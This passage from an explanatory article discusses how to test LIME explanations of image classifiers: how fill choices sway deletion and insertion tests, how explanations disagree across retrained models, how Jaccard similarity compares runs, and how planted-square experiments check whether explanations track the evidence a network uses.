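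Using the same fill for the explanation and the test can catch errors from too few masks or a surrogate that fits badly, but it can't catch a problem with the fill, because both share it. Jain and colleagues found a related problem when black squares changed ResNet-50's predictions almost regardless of which parts of the image the squares covered.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in deletion tests of more than 15 explanation methods, using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the fill. The paper also proves that the problem exists for linear models. The best methods include RISE and occlusion, which hide parts of the image, if the test sets pixels to zero, but if it adds random noise, the best are two methods that measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each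 pixel.

The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images very unlike the photographs the network was trained on. The test may mostly reward whichever method makes the image resemble those photographs fastest. None of the existing fills they tried removed information well while keeping the image natural, and inpainting didn't solve the problem either. They propose computing a fill for each network that leaves its second-to-last layer as close to inactive as possible. This requires access to the network's layers, so a LIME user who has only class probabilities can't do it.

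An easier precaution is to run the deletion test with two or three fills that LIME didn't use, and include a random ranking each time. If an explanation beats the random ranking only under the fill LIME used, it reflects that fill.

### Similar predictions from different evidence

Another possible test is to retrain the model, or replace it with an equally good one, and check whether the explanation recurs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, published in April 2026, applied this test to models that predict how authentic people think an image looks. Explanations are non-identifiable in this sense if models can predict the same judgements equally well while relying on different evidence. Good predictions then don't reveal which evidence people used.

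In the study, Re Depaolini and Hasson used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated. They kept the internal features of six pretrained vision networks unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. They did this ten times per architecture, varying the random starting point and the split between training and test images. The best architectures' predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.63, and noise in the ratings limited the highest achievable correlation to about 0.82.

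For LIME, they divided each image into at most 150 SLIC superpixels and generated 1,200 perturbed copies. Each superpixel had a 0.7 probability of staying visible, so the copies typically showed more of the image than the LIME package's copies, which hide about half of it. They filled the hidden superpixels with the mean colour of the whole image.

The maps were fairly similar across the ten versions of one architecture, with average correlations between 0.76 and 0.88. The sets of top superpixels agreed less. At the strictest cut-off, their average Jaccard similarity was between 0.39 and 0.52. A value of 0.5 means that two sets of equal size share two thirds of their members. Agreement between architectures was generally low.

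This disagreement doesn't prove LIME was wrong, because the architectures may really have used different parts of the images. The study found that two of them did use different information from the other four. People's ratings of authenticity and technical quality were closely correlated (0.84), so a model could predict authenticity well by predicting quality. After the researchers removed the part that quality could explain, the predictions of the two VGG networks had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03). For the other four architectures, the remaining correlation was between 0.15 and 0.24.

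Although the VGG networks were tracking something other than what the researchers had asked for, their LIME maps were consistent, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 between versions. Their surrogates also fitted best, with average R² values of 0.56 and 0.60, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for the other networks. A stable, well-fitting explanation can be faithful to a model that uses the wrong evidence, so it does not show that the model is good.

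Another result gives reason not to rely on the fit. When the researchers averaged the predictions of all 60 models and fitted LIME to the result, R² was between 0.6 and 0.7, but the LIME maps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by sliding black squares across the image. Some of this disagreement may come from the different fills and regions, and the black squares are not a neutral standard either.

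Two networks could both identify a Labrador correctly, one from its muzzle and the other from its coat. A viewer who expects the muzzle to matter would find the first network's explanation more convincing, although that expectation comes from how people recognise dogs.

### A practical check

A user can start testing an explanation by changing LIME's settings one at a time. In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues built an interactive tool that makes this easier for a network that classifies tumours in brain scans. Each row on the screen shows how the explanation changes as one setting, such as the segmentation algorithm, varies. The tool also records what the user has tried and places similar explanations near each other on a map.

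In one scenario that Laguna and colleagues describe, a user notices a separate cluster on this map. The cluster contains explanations made with very large superpixels, which mark most of the brain, including healthy tissue, as evidence of a tumour. Someone who saw only one of these pictures might have blamed the network instead of the superpixel size.

The tool encourages users to keep trying settings until they are satisfied, and its stated aim is an explanation that is faithful and agrees with the user's mental model. The risk is that a user who tries 36 settings and keeps the picture that looks right has selected it for plausibility. The developers have not yet tested the tool with users or added a numerical measure of agreement, which would help. Choosing the settings in advance and reporting every result is safer.

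Jaccard similarity (J) is a simple way to compare the superpixels that two runs highlight. Suppose the default run on a Labrador photograph of 299 by 299 pixels highlights superpixels 3, 8, 12, 20 and 31, which cover 12,000 pixels. The user then makes three separate changes, returning to the default settings before each one:

| Change | New top five | In both | In at least one | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
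| New seed | 3, 8, 12, 20, 44 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| New fill, same masks | 3, 12, 27, 44, 50 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| New segmentation | five regions covering 15,000 pixels | 9,000 pixels | 18,000 pixels | 0.50 |

A new segmentation renumbers and reshapes the superpixels, so the last row compares pixels instead. Its figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because large regions overlap more by chance. In this photograph, two random areas of these sizes would have a J of about 0.08, while two random sets of five out of 68 superpixels would average about 0.04.

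In this example the fill matters more than the seed. Only superpixels 3 and 12 stay in the top five after both changes, so if they cover the muzzle, the user can say that the muzzle matters under both fills and leave out the other three patches. With five patches, swapping one lowers J from 1 to 0.67, so a moderate value may reflect only a near-tie for fifth place. The weights show whether it does. SLICE's measures of sign changes and ranking can add detail, but J is easier to explain to someone who has never heard of LIME.

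One extra run per change is too few, because some of the difference could be noise from the masks. Ten seeds at the default settings give 45 pairs of runs, which show the normal variation much better. To test changes to the fill and the segmentation, one can average the weights over ten seeds before choosing the top five. The surrogate's R² belongs next to every picture, preferably calculated on masks that LIME didn't use for the fit.

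We can't tell from these runs whether LIME finds the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary network. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by testing LIME on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any document, so the researchers knew exactly which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. That is a strong result for text, where deleting a word needs no fill and the boundaries between words are already clear.

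One can test explanations of images by training a network to rely on a known feature. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes adding a square to the top left corner of every fox photograph and the top right corner of every cat photograph. For the Labrador example, the user could train a copy of the network with a small red square in the corner of every Labrador photograph and in no other photographs. The user should first confirm that the copy relies on the square. If it does, removing the square should make "Labrador" much less likely, and adding it to a photograph of a poodle should make "Labrador" much more likely.

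The user then runs LIME on this copy with the same settings as for the original picture, and counts how often LIME ranks the square first. The user should also run LIME on the same photographs with a second copy, trained with squares scattered at random over all the classes. LIME should rarely highlight the square for this second copy. If it highlights the square for both copies, its explanations reflect how conspicuous the square is, not what the network uses.

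If LIME finds the square in all 20 photographs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. Squares are also usually easy to find because they have sharp edges and a distinct colour, so LIME might find them but miss a tint or a texture. Even so, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report patch-based shortcuts that conventional methods failed to expose. They found these shortcuts by tracing predictions back to regions of particular training images.

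The planted square tests LIME's settings on a copy of the network, so the original needs a separate test. Before Ribeiro and colleagues showed anyone an explanation, they knew from their husky classifier's predictions on 60 other photographs that it relied on snow. The same approach works for a Labrador network. If LIME's picture suggests that the network relies on the face, the user can collect photographs of Labradors indoors, on snow and in water, some with the face turned away, and see which ones the network gets wrong.
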